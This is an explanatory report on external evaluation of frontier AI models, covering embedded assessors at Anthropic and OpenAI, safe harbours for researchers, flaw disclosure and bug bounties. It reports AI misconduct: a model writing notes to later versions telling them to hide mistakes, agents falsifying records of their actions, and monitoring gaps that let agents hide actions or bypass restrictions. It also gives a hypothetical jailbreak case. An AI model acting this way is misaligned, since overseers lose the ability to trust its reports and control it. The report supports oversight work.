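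The incidents support RUSI's position better than they support a general restriction. None of them resulted from giving evaluators activations, gradients or weights, so withholding these would not have helped. Keeping the ordinary filters on would have helped, and Anthropic says its filters would have blocked what its models did, but this would have defeated the purpose of a capability test. Some security measures even require more access. For example, an evaluator can't monitor a model's reasoning if the developer hides it.

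RUSI's recommendation still needs a limit. A test that nobody can contain should wait, as Anthropic's did. That pause lasted at most 39 days and ended with specific conditions for resuming. The model's release should wait too. Otherwise, the developer avoids the risk of the test but releases a less thoroughly tested model.

A developer that refuses access permanently should have to name the risk, the protections it considered and why they fall short. The matrix is useful for this. Evaluators can't answer a refusal that cites only "security reasons", but they can answer a specific objection. If the developer objects that fine-tuning could let someone plant a hidden trigger, for example, they can work on a copy that the developer deletes afterwards.

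### A checklist before the test starts

The checklist combines the practices of Anthropic and UK AISI with the protections that Hurel and colleagues recommend. The checks on fictional names, the trial alarm and the release date are additions.

| Check | Who confirms it |
|---|---|
| Each type of access serves a stated purpose and has a protection against its main risks | Both |
| Only named people have access, and their keys expire when the test ends | Developer |
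| Written rules cover the storage and deletion of transcripts and the reporting of dangerous findings | Both |
| The environment connects only to the model, and someone has just tested this | Evaluator; the developer repeats the test |
| Any internet access has a written reason, a list of permitted uses and a way to halt the run | Both |
| The model has tried to find a way out under supervision, without internet access | Evaluator |
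| No fictional company, website or software package shares its name with a real one | Evaluator |
| The task is solvable by the intended route | Evaluator |
| The prompt gives the targets, permitted actions and limits as instructions | Whoever writes the prompt; the other side reads it |
| The monitor has stopped a harmless trial violation, and a person is on duty to respond | Evaluator |
| The developer can cut off the model at any hour | Developer |
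| A contact list says who will warn affected outsiders and other testers, and how soon | Both |
| The release date can move if the test has to stop | Developer |

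## Placing evaluators inside the company

Most outside evaluators have tested a finished or nearly finished model through a remote connection. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock et al., September 2026) argues that such testing misses risks that depend on how a company trains its models and uses them internally. It proposes embedded assessments, in which outsiders get access similar to an employee's.

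### Risks that tests of a finished model miss

A model can acquire a fault in training that leaves no visible trace in the version an evaluator receives. Charnock and colleagues describe one possible cause, which Anthropic disclosed. A technical error made the rewards in 8% of training episodes depend partly on what the model wrote in its private reasoning. Such rewards can teach a model to write reasoning that looks good. If testers then find nothing suspicious in the chain of thought, they can't tell whether the model had no suspicious reasoning or had learned not to write it down. METR had to rely on OpenAI's assurance that training had put no direct pressure of this kind on GPT-5's reasoning, but an evaluator with access to the training records could check.

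According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol started writing notes to later versions of itself during training, telling them to hide mistakes and unsafe behaviour from users. Someone testing only the release version might notice that it concealed mistakes, but would not learn when the concealment began or whether OpenAI's monitors caught it.

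Internal use adds risks that depend on the company as much as on the model. Developers let models write code, run experiments, and train, evaluate and monitor other models. These internal agents may have fewer guardrails than the public product, and some may be able to access the model's weights or start training runs. The damage an agent could do depends on its permissions and on who is monitoring it. A developer could build a replica of its systems for remote testers, but the testers would struggle to verify that it was accurate, and it would soon be out of date.

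A company's summary figures don't solve this problem, because the small share of activity that its monitoring leaves out can include the most dangerous activity. OpenAI has reported that its monitoring leaves out less than 0.1% of traffic, yet it did not cover the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in. An evaluator therefore needs to know which activity the company leaves out as well as how much.

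Charnock and colleagues accept that evaluators could in theory get the same access from their own offices. They prefer on-site work because the company doesn't have to expose sensitive systems over the internet, and because evaluators can question staff and compare the documents with what they see. But they attribute most of the benefit to the deeper access, so working on-site without it would add little to an ordinary evaluation.

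### The first two engagements

METR carried out the first embedded assessment in March 2026. One of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal agents and found previously unknown weaknesses.

The second followed the Hugging Face break-in. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research investigated and spent six days on site. They had about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries to review, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which used roughly $400,000 in API credits. They acknowledged in their report that these agents had much worse judgement than human researchers. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident, hard to understand or missing key details.

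The evidence also had gaps. The investigators estimated that the transcripts lacked about 10% of the agents' activity, and found that the agents had used techniques for falsifying the record of their own actions in roughly 7% of the transcripts they reviewed. The investigators had no direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure data. They also could not query the model involved, so they could not test an explanation by putting the model back in the same situation and changing one detail at a time. Their explanation of why the agents acted as they did is therefore less certain than their account of what the agents did.

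Evaluators already inside the company could have started sooner, because they would have had contracts, accounts and some knowledge of the systems. Charnock and colleagues expect this to be one of the main benefits of a permanent arrangement.

### Seven design choices

The paper divides the design of an embedded assessment into seven questions. The table gives the options and the paper's recommendations.

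| Question | Options | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| What do evaluators examine? | Monitoring of internal agents; security controls and permissions; model alignment | At least these three |
| How do they gather information? | Infrastructure, staff, documents | All three, with the access of employees who do similar risk assessments or of senior alignment researchers |
| How long do they stay? | A fixed period, a flexible period or continuously | Continuously; flexible periods as a stopgap |
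| When do they assess? | When the developer chooses; at intervals; after certain events; unannounced | All the time, with targeted investigations after serious incidents or material changes |
| What terms apply? | Access, security, independence, legal protection | Agree on all four in advance |
| What do they publish? | Nothing; a statement that the review took place; a summary; a detailed report | A detailed report at least every quarter |
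| Who hears about serious problems? | Nobody in particular; a senior employee; an oversight body; a government | A named senior employee, then the board or another oversight body; later also a government |

The three areas build on one another. Evaluators would ask whether monitoring covers the activity that matters, recognises harmful behaviour that an agent tries to hide, and gets a warning to someone in time to act. Companies may neglect the last step. Anthropic says it has not extensively evaluated the stages in which software summarises the warnings and people review them.

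Security controls limit the damage when monitoring fails. An evaluator could instruct a capable model to break out of a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, and see whether anyone at the company notices. Evaluators could also compare the company's security rules with its practice. For example, Anthropic reports that only some of its internal agents run in sandboxes, so an outsider could check whether the other agents have access that calls for stronger containment. Evaluators would also test models' alignment throughout training and use, and judge whether the company's alignment methods will still work on more capable models.

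If evaluators ask for further information, the company should provide it unless it has a specific reason not to, and it should explain that reason to them. This rule helps when an evaluator finds something that nobody foresaw when writing the contract.

A permanent team can keep up as a company changes its models and monitors, whereas the findings of a three-week visit can soon be out of date. It also achieves some of what an unannounced inspection would, because the company can't prepare just before the evaluators arrive. The drawback is that each team spends all its time on one developer, in a field that is short of people.

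Working on site also gives evaluators more chances to learn trade secrets, sometimes by accident, as when they overhear a conversation or see how engineers solve a problem. Charnock and colleagues suggest company-owned devices, separate work areas, checks on notes that leave the building, and a waiting period before an evaluator can join a competitor. They argue that an evaluator under these restrictions may be less of a risk in some respects than an employee who can move directly to a rival. This argument is a good response to companies' worries about leaks, but waiting periods may make it even harder to recruit evaluators.

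The legal risk is more awkward. A court could demand an AI evaluator's findings, just as a US federal court once ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach. As long as assessments are voluntary, only companies that invite scrutiny take on this risk. The paper mentions exit clauses that would let a developer withdraw before publication, but these would undermine its recommendation that evaluators keep editorial control, because a company could leave as soon as it saw an unfavorable draft.

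After each report, the developer should publish its response, including which recommendations it will adopt and how. Serious or unresolved concerns would go to a body within the company's own governance, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Under the paper's proposal, evaluators would involve a government only as the practice matures, and only when other mechanisms have failed to address a particularly serious concern. Until then, evaluators who fail to persuade the company's oversight body can do little except publish.

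### From the September pledges to the agreements

In September 2026 Dario Amodei wrote that Anthropic was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators, because they were key to verifying that companies follow their stated safety practices. Sam Altman responded on 12 September by promising outside evaluators "employee-like access" at OpenAI. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support but did not make the same commitment.

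On 22 September OpenAI published four areas for outside assessors to examine and seven principles for their work. One principle gives the company time to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). The delay makes sense for a flaw that attackers could exploit, but it needs a deadline, or a slow repair could hold up a report indefinitely.

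Anthropic announced its three-tier arrangement on 15 October. METR is the only evaluator in the top tier, which offers employee-like access. Evaluators in the lower two tiers receive less information. Anthropic's work with SecureBio and Faculty was still at an early stage, and Reuters reported that the company was also talking to others, including Hugging Face.

Six METR employees have Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. The METR employees cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture.

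The exclusion of architecture may matter most, because some designs could give a model more control over its chain of thought and so make monitoring less reliable. Charnock and colleagues propose that embedded evaluators measure this effect. METR could still test whether monitors work on a new model, but it might not learn which design change had weakened them.

OpenAI announced its four agreements a month later. Apollo Research will examine four claims:

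- Training did not reward models for subverting the company's control.
- Demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

The third claim depends on the fourth, because detecting no attempts means little if the monitors would have missed them. In the first stage, Apollo will get access to selected public and unreleased models, checkpoints, training data, monitoring systems and staff. UA.News notes that Apollo's access covers only agreed claims, models and periods.

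METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. METR can set its own priorities within that run. The two organisations have also provisionally agreed on another test of OpenAI's monitors, according to the announcement quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out unusually full terms. Transluce will review the alignment tests that OpenAI runs on its models late in training, to see how well the tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (earning a reward without doing the intended task). Goodfire will study the models' internals to help OpenAI monitor and debug training.

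The table compares the five arrangements.

| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | METR at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI | Goodfire at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Six | Six | – | OpenAI approves each person | Interpretability researchers |
| Duration | Ongoing | Four months | First phase covers one training run | Six weeks from early December | – |
| Systems open | Most of what the company's risk assessment teams use | Selected models, checkpoints, code, training data and monitoring records | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | A handful of models with raw chains of thought; selected tests, transcripts and safety documents | Model internals and training runs |
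| Contact with employees | Anthropic encourages it | People OpenAI selects; Apollo can suggest others | – | People OpenAI has approved | – |
| Payment | No fee, under METR's own policy | – | No fee, under METR's own policy | No fee; OpenAI covers computing costs | – |
| Redaction | Narrow categories; METR can dispute them publicly | Confidential information, but not just because it is unfavourable | – | Intellectual property and other non-public information | – |
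| Publication | METR's own assessments, without a company veto | Two reports | – | One report, with no results on internal-only models | Some findings; the work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers |
| Escalation | – | – | – | OpenAI contact, then executives and the Safety and Security Committee | – |

OpenAI also has protocols for embedded assessments that cover dispute resolution, conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods.

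### Criticisms of the agreements

Critics compared OpenAI's terms with Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that "the assessors have very narrow scopes." By her reading, only two of the four organisations could talk to employees, and none could read the company's internal Slack messages. She said interviews matter because employees can tell evaluators what the evaluators are missing.

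If an OpenAI employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, Apollo must involve the company before having a substantive conversation. An employee worried about a cover-up would therefore have good reason not to contact Apollo. In October, METR had proposed that developers allow private staff interviews, which would reduce this problem. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list.

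A second rule bars Apollo from publishing information from these conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. This protects OpenAI against rumours and misunderstandings, but it also lets the company withhold confirmation of something true. Apollo can then tell readers that OpenAI declined to confirm information and explain how this limits Apollo's conclusions. Apollo considers the right to explain such limits essential to the agreement.

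The ban on publishing results about internal-only models works against the purpose of embedding evaluators. Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but its public report can cover only released models. The Safety and Security Committee will receive the complete version. Transluce may still be able to show publicly that a test misses deception by demonstrating it on a released model. If the test fails only on the internal model, the public won't see the result.

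Some of the criticism concerns scope. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be less extensive than METR had proposed in October. METR had said that evaluators would ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, also objects that the company gives each assessor different terms and has the final say on much of what they investigate. Different terms are reasonable when the tasks differ. The company's control over further access is harder to defend, but Transluce has promised to report what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

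Goodfire's role looks more like a contractor's, as Mowshowitz argues. He cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion but Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire's work may well make models safer, but when OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience, the work adds to OpenAI's in-house testing more than it checks that testing.

Small evaluation teams are a problem at both companies. Anthropic's review of its cyber evaluations covered 141,006 test runs. Six people spending ten minutes on each run would need almost two years of full-time work to read them all. A team of this size has to read samples, use AI to search the rest and rely on employees to point out where to look. OpenAI's approved list therefore makes the shortage of evaluators worse, while Anthropic makes it somewhat easier to manage by encouraging employees to talk to METR.

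OpenAI's general reply is that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on frontier assurances, described the access as deep and said it covered the tools and models most important for assessing key safety claims. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as also arguing that the access lets assessors find failures the company had not anticipated.

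These replies explain the limits, but they don't show that OpenAI has kept Altman's promise. Transluce says that its access is not comparable to "employee-like" access, and Apollo calls its project a pilot *towards* embedded evaluations. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but reaches the same conclusion. He also notes that OpenAI presented them as fulfilling the White House Accord without mentioning Altman's promise, and he fears that the company is retreating from that promise. Transluce, at least, plans a more complete assessment with broader access in early 2027, which suggests that it isn't. The details of that assessment will provide the first real evidence of whether OpenAI meant the pilot as a step towards keeping the promise or as a substitute for it.

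### The comparison with bank examiners

Anthropic compares METR's position to that of the inspectors whom regulators place permanently in the largest banks. The working conditions are similar. Charnock and colleagues report that inspectors from the European Central Bank get secured offices inside the bank and read-only access to relevant systems. American law imposes a one-year wait before certain senior examiners can take paid work with a bank they examined.

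US law allows federal examiners to look into all the affairs of a national bank and to question its officers under oath. The bank can't choose another examiner or keep part of its business off limits. METR, by contrast, works inside Anthropic at the company's invitation, and it has no statute to rely on when the company refuses to show it the model's architecture.

Suppose a bank examiner and an embedded evaluator each find that a company has left an important control switched off. The examiner reports this to a regulator, which can order the bank to fix the problem. The evaluator can recommend a fix and, if the company does nothing, publish the finding.

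Publication matters more in AI than in banking. Bank examiners can normally keep their reports confidential because their regulator has the power to act on them. Evaluators embedded in AI companies have no such regulator behind them, so a redaction can remove most of their influence. Transluce has the right to go to the Safety and Security Committee, but this is a weaker safeguard than reporting to a regulator because the committee belongs to the board of OpenAI's own foundation.

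Other public authorities do have legal powers over AI companies. In the week of OpenAI's announcement, California sued the company, and the state's attorney general said the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". A court can order OpenAI to produce evidence in such a case, but usually only after something has gone wrong. The Illinois audits will come closer to bank examination when they start in 2028, because auditors will have a legal right to the materials they reasonably need, although each company will still hire its own auditor.

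For now, METR's position at Anthropic resembles that of an invited consultant with unusually strong rights to publish. The voluntary arrangement was quick to set up, with METR's team in place about a month after Amodei's pledge. A law would take longer, but it could require a company to keep its evaluators after a damaging report.

### Findings published so far

On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research published the results of another exercise at OpenAI. It ran from 21 July to 11 August and appears to have been separate from their Hugging Face investigation. Each organisation sent one researcher, who had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff. OpenAI staff accompanied the researchers on site, and the devices the company issued to the researchers never left the building.

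The two researchers found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. Agents could have used one to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitoring. The researchers also found a possible way for OpenAI's Codex agents to get around security restrictions and act with their users' full permissions. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this.

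These findings support the case for embedding, since a remote tester with only the finished model could hardly have examined the monitoring system. But the public may learn little from such evaluations. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the evaluators had agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently disclose that it had done so. The November agreements with Apollo and Transluce are better in this respect because both organisations can say how redactions affected their conclusions.

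The findings describe OpenAI's monitoring up to and including 21 July, and the company was already expanding the system during the exercise. By the time the summary appeared three months later, the system it described had changed. Charnock and colleagues want to solve this problem with continuous assessment.

Reports under the November agreements will take longer. Transluce's six weeks start in early December and end in mid-January 2027 at the earliest. Apollo did not announce a start date, but its four months would run until mid-March even if they began on the day of the announcement. If METR follows the quarterly schedule that Charnock and colleagues recommend, its first report on Anthropic is due by mid-January.

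## Protecting researchers who test without an agreement

The evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI have contracts that specify what they may do, but most people who study AI models have no contract with the developer. They use the public product, under terms of service that may forbid the tests they want to run. Their work still matters because they can start as soon as a model is released, without having to be selected. Independent researchers have found, for example, that safeguards fail in less widely spoken languages.

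### What these researchers risk

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) found that the terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and others prohibited jailbreaking and similar tests. A researcher who breaks those terms breaches a contract, so the company can close the account or sue.

Account suspension is the more immediate danger. The paper reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and, most often, Midjourney, the maker of an image generator, have suspended researchers. Midjourney repeatedly suspended, without warning or explanation, an artist who was investigating whether its images plagiarised existing work. Suspended users can lose hundreds of dollars in fees, and blocks on their credit cards and email addresses make it hard to open new accounts. A suspension also stops any other research that depends on the account.

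Two American laws add to the risk. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act allows lawsuits against people who access a computer without authorisation or go beyond the access they have, and Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act allows them against people who bypass technical protections on copyrighted works. It is unclear how either law applies to someone who uses prompts to get around a chatbot's refusal. The paper cites no lawsuit against an AI safety researcher. Its examples of legal action come from computer security and from OpenAI's dispute with the New York Times, which OpenAI accused of hacking ChatGPT to build a copyright case.

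The US government can grant exemptions from Section 1201, and one already protects good-faith security research. Researchers petitioned for another exemption to cover studies of bias in generative AI. The Librarian of Congress rejected the petition in October 2024, after the Copyright Office advised that the obstacles to this research came mainly from companies' own account rules and terms rather than from Section 1201. Researchers may be able to rely on the security exemption if the flaw they are studying is also a security flaw, but no exemption covers AI safety research in general. The next regular decision on exemptions is due in October 2027.

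Fear of these consequences changes what people study. According to Longpre and colleagues, many researchers wait for someone else to go first and then copy that person's methods. Some choose milder tests or share their findings only with close contacts. Much of the work is on Meta's Llama models, which researchers can run on their own machines without risking an account, and on OpenAI's models, because OpenAI often enforced its rules loosely. People without connections at the companies have more to fear. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, a talk published by FAR.AI, the speaker said these researchers also worry about their chances of getting a job at the companies.

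This evidence comes from informal conversations among the paper's authors and their colleagues, so it can't show how common the problem is. It also leaves out anyone who was too worried to start testing. Adan and colleagues repeated the warning in November 2026, but they cite the 2024 paper for it.

### A legal and a technical safe harbour

A safe harbour is a promise not to punish people who follow stated rules. Longpre and colleagues ask developers for a legal safe harbour, which covers lawsuits, and a technical one, which covers account suspensions. The table shows the proposed promises alongside the risks.

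| Risk | What the developer would promise | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Suspended account | Reasonable efforts not to penalise good-faith research, a transparent appeal, and reinstatement after a mistake | Lost time during the appeal |
| Breach of contract | To waive terms that forbid the research | The waiver covers only research under the policy |
| Computer-misuse law | To treat the research as authorised | Criminal charges, which a company cannot rule out |
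| Copyright law | To make no claim over bypassed protections | Criminal liability in some commercial cases |
| Lawsuit by someone else | To make known that the researcher acted in good faith | The other party can still sue |

In return, researchers would test only the systems the policy covers and promptly report what they find. They would keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. They would not disrupt services, destroy data or invade anyone's privacy. If a flaw exposed other people's data, they would have to stop, report it and delete their copies of the data.

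The value of these protections depends on who decides whether a researcher acted in good faith. When the paper appeared, Meta and Anthropic offered safe harbours for security research but reserved "final and sole discretion" over that decision, so either company could withdraw protection from a researcher whose findings embarrassed it. The paper proposes judging the researcher's conduct afterwards against published rules, if necessary in court. To protect researchers' accounts, it suggests that universities or nonprofits approve researchers in advance, or that an independent body review suspensions. Advance approval has a precedent at Meta, which used the University of Michigan as an intermediary for research on social media data. It would work less well if the developer chose only a few friendly institutions.

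A developer can make these promises without a new law. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests that developers publish explicit permission to test and a commitment not to retaliate. OpenAI extended its safe harbour to "academic model safety research" after seeing a draft of the 2024 paper, although the authors still thought the scope was somewhat unclear.

Governments would have to address the risk of criminal prosecution. In 2022 the US Justice Department said prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research, but its definition of such research refers to security flaws, which may not include a chatbot's encouragement of self-harm. Disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) found that none of the ten state bills it examined has a safe harbour for security research carried out with the help of AI.

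### Whether safe harbours shelter misuse

Developers can object that criminals would pose as researchers. Someone caught asking for help with a weapon could claim to be testing the safeguards, and a developer that had promised not to penalise research might hesitate to close the account.

Longpre and colleagues reply that protection depends on how people act, not on what they call themselves. Anyone who breaks the law, exploits a flaw or fails to report it gets no protection, and the developer must still prevent misuse. This argument is convincing for the legal safe harbour. The threat of a lawsuit for breach of contract probably deters universities more than it deters criminals, so a developer gives up little by dropping it.

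The reply is weaker for account suspensions, because a judgement made afterwards comes too late if the user has already obtained dangerous instructions. The paper acknowledges that the main difficulty is telling researchers from attackers. An appeals process seems the safer of its two solutions, because the developer could suspend a suspicious account at once and restore it when the researcher produced a test plan and a report. The developer could also leave its filters on, since the proposed promise concerns penalties on accounts. For the most dangerous subjects, advance approval would still make sense, preferably by someone other than the developer.

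### From a flaw report to coordinated disclosure

A protected researcher still needs somewhere to report a flaw. According to Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025), researchers usually either email the developer privately, and the report disappears, or post the flaw on social media. Software companies have a better-established process called coordinated disclosure, in which the finder gives the company time to fix a flaw before publishing it. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, by Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, proposed a version for AI that covers more than security flaws.

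The 2025 paper *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, which has 34 authors, worked this out in more detail. AI needs a shared process because flaws are often "transferable", meaning that an attack on one model also works on others. Longpre and Appel (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, summarise the proposal, which would work roughly as follows:

1. The researcher fills in a standard report. It identifies the system and the time, describes the flaw and how to reproduce it, names the policy it violates and adds tags for sorting. If the flaw is a bad answer, the report also says how often the answer appears.
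2. The researcher submits the report to the developer, anonymously if necessary, or to a new Disclosure Coordination Center.
3. The developer reproduces the flaw, decides how urgent it is and stays in contact with the researcher while fixing it.
4. The center sends the report to others who may be affected, including rival developers, companies that host the model, makers of apps built on it and government agencies.
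5. For sensitive flaws, the center sets a delay before publication and considers requests for more time. The public then gets the report.

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) describes how the fourth step could run automatically. Each organisation would subscribe to tags, so Meta, for example, would receive every report tagged "Llama 3.3".

Little of this exists yet. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 channels for reporting AI flaws and incidents, and only three accepted anonymous reports. The forms had between seven and 53 fields. The paper also found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) notes that a researcher might need a day or more to fill in the forms to warn a dozen organisations.

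Their remedy, also called FLARE-AI, is a free website that produces one report for many recipients. The user first states whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether a malicious person could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, the site directs the user to the proper authorities, because possessing or submitting it can be a crime. Otherwise the user fills in at least six fields and chooses who should get the report. At its launch in July 2026, the site was a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations. One possible recipient is Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, which can coordinate a fix among several companies, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. But no recipient has to act on a report. An American bill described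 in El Destape's *La herramienta que las tecnológicas no quieren que conozcas* would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write reporting standards and keep a central database.

### What policies and bounties cover in 2026

A bug bounty pays outsiders for flaws they report. Most AI bounties began by covering software security flaws, such as those that expose customers' data. They now cover some safety flaws, but rarely the ones that researchers who test safeguards look for.

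| Developer | Open to anyone | Closed or handled elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Security bounty; Safety Bug Bounty since March 2026 | Jailbreaks, in occasional private campaigns |
| Google | AI vulnerability programme, covering three of four types of prompt attack | Harmful content, through separate channels |
| Anthropic | Form for reporting security vulnerabilities | Model safety bounty, by invitation |

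The entries for Google and Anthropic come from Longpre and colleagues, who looked at the companies' forms between July 2025 and January 2026.

OpenAI (2026) says its Safety Bug Bounty accepts reports of abuse and safety risks that are not security vulnerabilities. These include agents that take forbidden actions on a large scale, or that obey instructions an attacker has hidden in a web page. But jailbreaks are out of scope, Help Net Security reports in *Make OpenAI's models misbehave and earn a reward*. One private campaign offers $25,000 for a jailbreak that defeats all five of OpenAI's biosafety questions. It covers only GPT-5.5 in Codex Desktop and requires an application and a non-disclosure agreement, according to *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum.

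Smaller companies often offer researchers less protection. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) found 96 AI companies with no channel for reporting vulnerabilities.

In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs bounty programmes for other companies, made legal protection easier for companies to offer by publishing a standard safe harbour for AI research. According to Help Net Security's *HackerOne extends Safe Harbor protections to AI testing* (2026), companies that adopt it promise to refrain from suing researchers, to waive restrictive terms to a limited extent and to support researchers whom others sue. The safe harbour covers only systems that the adopting company owns or controls. The article named no AI developer that had adopted it.

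Open programmes may also become harder to run. GitHub, which hosts software projects, split its bug bounty into a public and a private scheme after receiving many AI-generated reports (Hale, 2026, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*). If AI developers do the same, newcomers could again need an invitation. Requiring a reproducible example and a measured failure rate would screen out many poor reports without excluding unknown researchers.

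### A safeguard failure common to several models

Suppose a university researcher finds that rewriting a request in an invented code makes a chatbot help with a cyberattack. The method works in 120 of 200 attempts on company A's model. It also works on an open-weight (downloadable) model she runs on her own computer. She suspects the models of companies B and C have the same weakness. Company A has a safe harbour for AI safety research, B has one for software security only, and C has published no policy.

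The researcher should not test companies B's and C's models herself. Company A's promise doesn't protect her if she does, and B and C can each try the method on their own models within minutes. She can truthfully tell them that it worked on two other models and may work on theirs.

Next she has to decide how long to wait before publishing. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* is a useful model. Transluce treats a jailbreak as a security vulnerability if the jailbreak works broadly or assists with something like a serious cyberattack. It generally tells the developer first and publishes within 60 days, unless both sides agree to a longer period because the developer is making a genuine effort to fix the flaw. It decides case by case about behavioural flaws such as sycophancy, because publicity may help customers choose a safer product and there may be no quick fix. Her jailbreak counts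 as a security vulnerability, so if she notifies everyone on 1 February 2027, she can publish on 2 April, or on 2 May under the more usual 90 days.

She should write to A, B, C and the publisher of the open-weight model on the same day, so that none of them learns of the flaw from a competitor's fix. Before entering any private bounty, she needs to read its non-disclosure agreement. If the agreement covers the jailbreak itself, accepting the money could prevent her from warning the other three.

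She can give A her name, because its policy protects her. Giving her name to B and C is riskier, since she may have accounts with them that she needs for other work. Transluce's policy allows it to skip advance notice to developers that offer no safe harbour. Skipping notice puts pressure on such companies, but in this case it would also leave C's customers exposed. A better choice is to send the report through a coordinator and ask it to withhold her name. GitHub's bounty has a similar rule. Before GitHub passes a report's contents to another affected company, it gets a promise not to take legal action, and it reveals the researcher's identity only with written permission.

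When the period ends, she can publish the general method, the 60% success rate and each company's response. She should leave out the code, because nobody can repair copies of the open-weight model that people have already downloaded. She should also withhold some of her 200 prompts from A until it announces a fix. If those prompts still work after the fix, A has blocked the examples she sent without correcting the weakness.

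## Whether outside evaluation can replace in-house testing

Contracted evaluators, embedded teams and unaffiliated researchers work alongside a developer's own testers. Because the developer has a stake in the results, a sceptic could ask why anyone should rely on its tests at all. *Frontier AI Auditing* compares in-house testing to companies "grading their own homework", which has often gone badly in other industries.

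### Four ways to combine outside and in-house work

| Relation | What outsiders do | What they can find | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement | Test the model instead of the developer | Faults the developer would rather not report | Nobody tests the model between their assessments |
| Replication | Run the developer's tests again | Bugs, and scores that depend on small details of the set-up | A badly designed test gives the same wrong answer twice |
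| Review | Examine the developer's methods, results and reasoning | Weak arguments and misreported evidence | They rely on the developer to have run the tests properly |
| Addition | Test something the developer did not, or use a different method | New faults | Their results may be hard to compare with the developer's |

The Frontier Model Forum divides outside work by purpose. Its "confirmation" category covers replication and review, and its other two, "robustness" and "supplementation", mostly correspond to addition. It has no category for replacement, and it says outside assessments "can complement – but do not replace" a company's internal safety processes and governance. The Forum represents the developers, who would lose most from replacement, so its authority alone is not enough to support this position. The main reason it gives is that internal teams know their systems and development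 processes deeply.

Outside evaluation already replaces in-house testing on a small scale. For example, when a developer has no staff who can test for a classified risk, a government institute may run the only test. The dispute is about whether outsiders should take over the rest of the testing.

To check a developer's results by replicating them, outsiders need the exact prompts, the scoring rules and a nearly identical version of the model. The Forum says this is often difficult to arrange, and perfect replication may be impossible if sharing the method would reveal trade secrets. A model can also answer the same question differently each time, so two teams running the same test may get different scores.

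### The case for replacement

A developer chooses what to test, when to stop testing and which results to publish, and a reassuring result usually saves it money. Its staff can bias the results without lying, by looking for mistakes when a result is alarming but accepting reassuring results unchecked. They will then correct only the errors that make a model look more dangerous than it is. Outsiders with nothing to gain from a release have less reason to check so selectively.

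Readers often can't check for such bias. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* looked at developers' tests of whether their models can help with biological weapons. It concluded that readers could clearly interpret only the benchmarks, which are sets of closed questions that software marks automatically. Benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. The companies had published too little about their other tests to show what a given score meant.

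Publishing more does not fully solve the problem of trust. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report is 186 pages long, and in *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz credits the company with revealing alarming information that it did not have to disclose. His view of the report is moderately positive, provided that Anthropic is "not silently omitting the worst of it". Readers can't check that condition from the report alone, however long it is.

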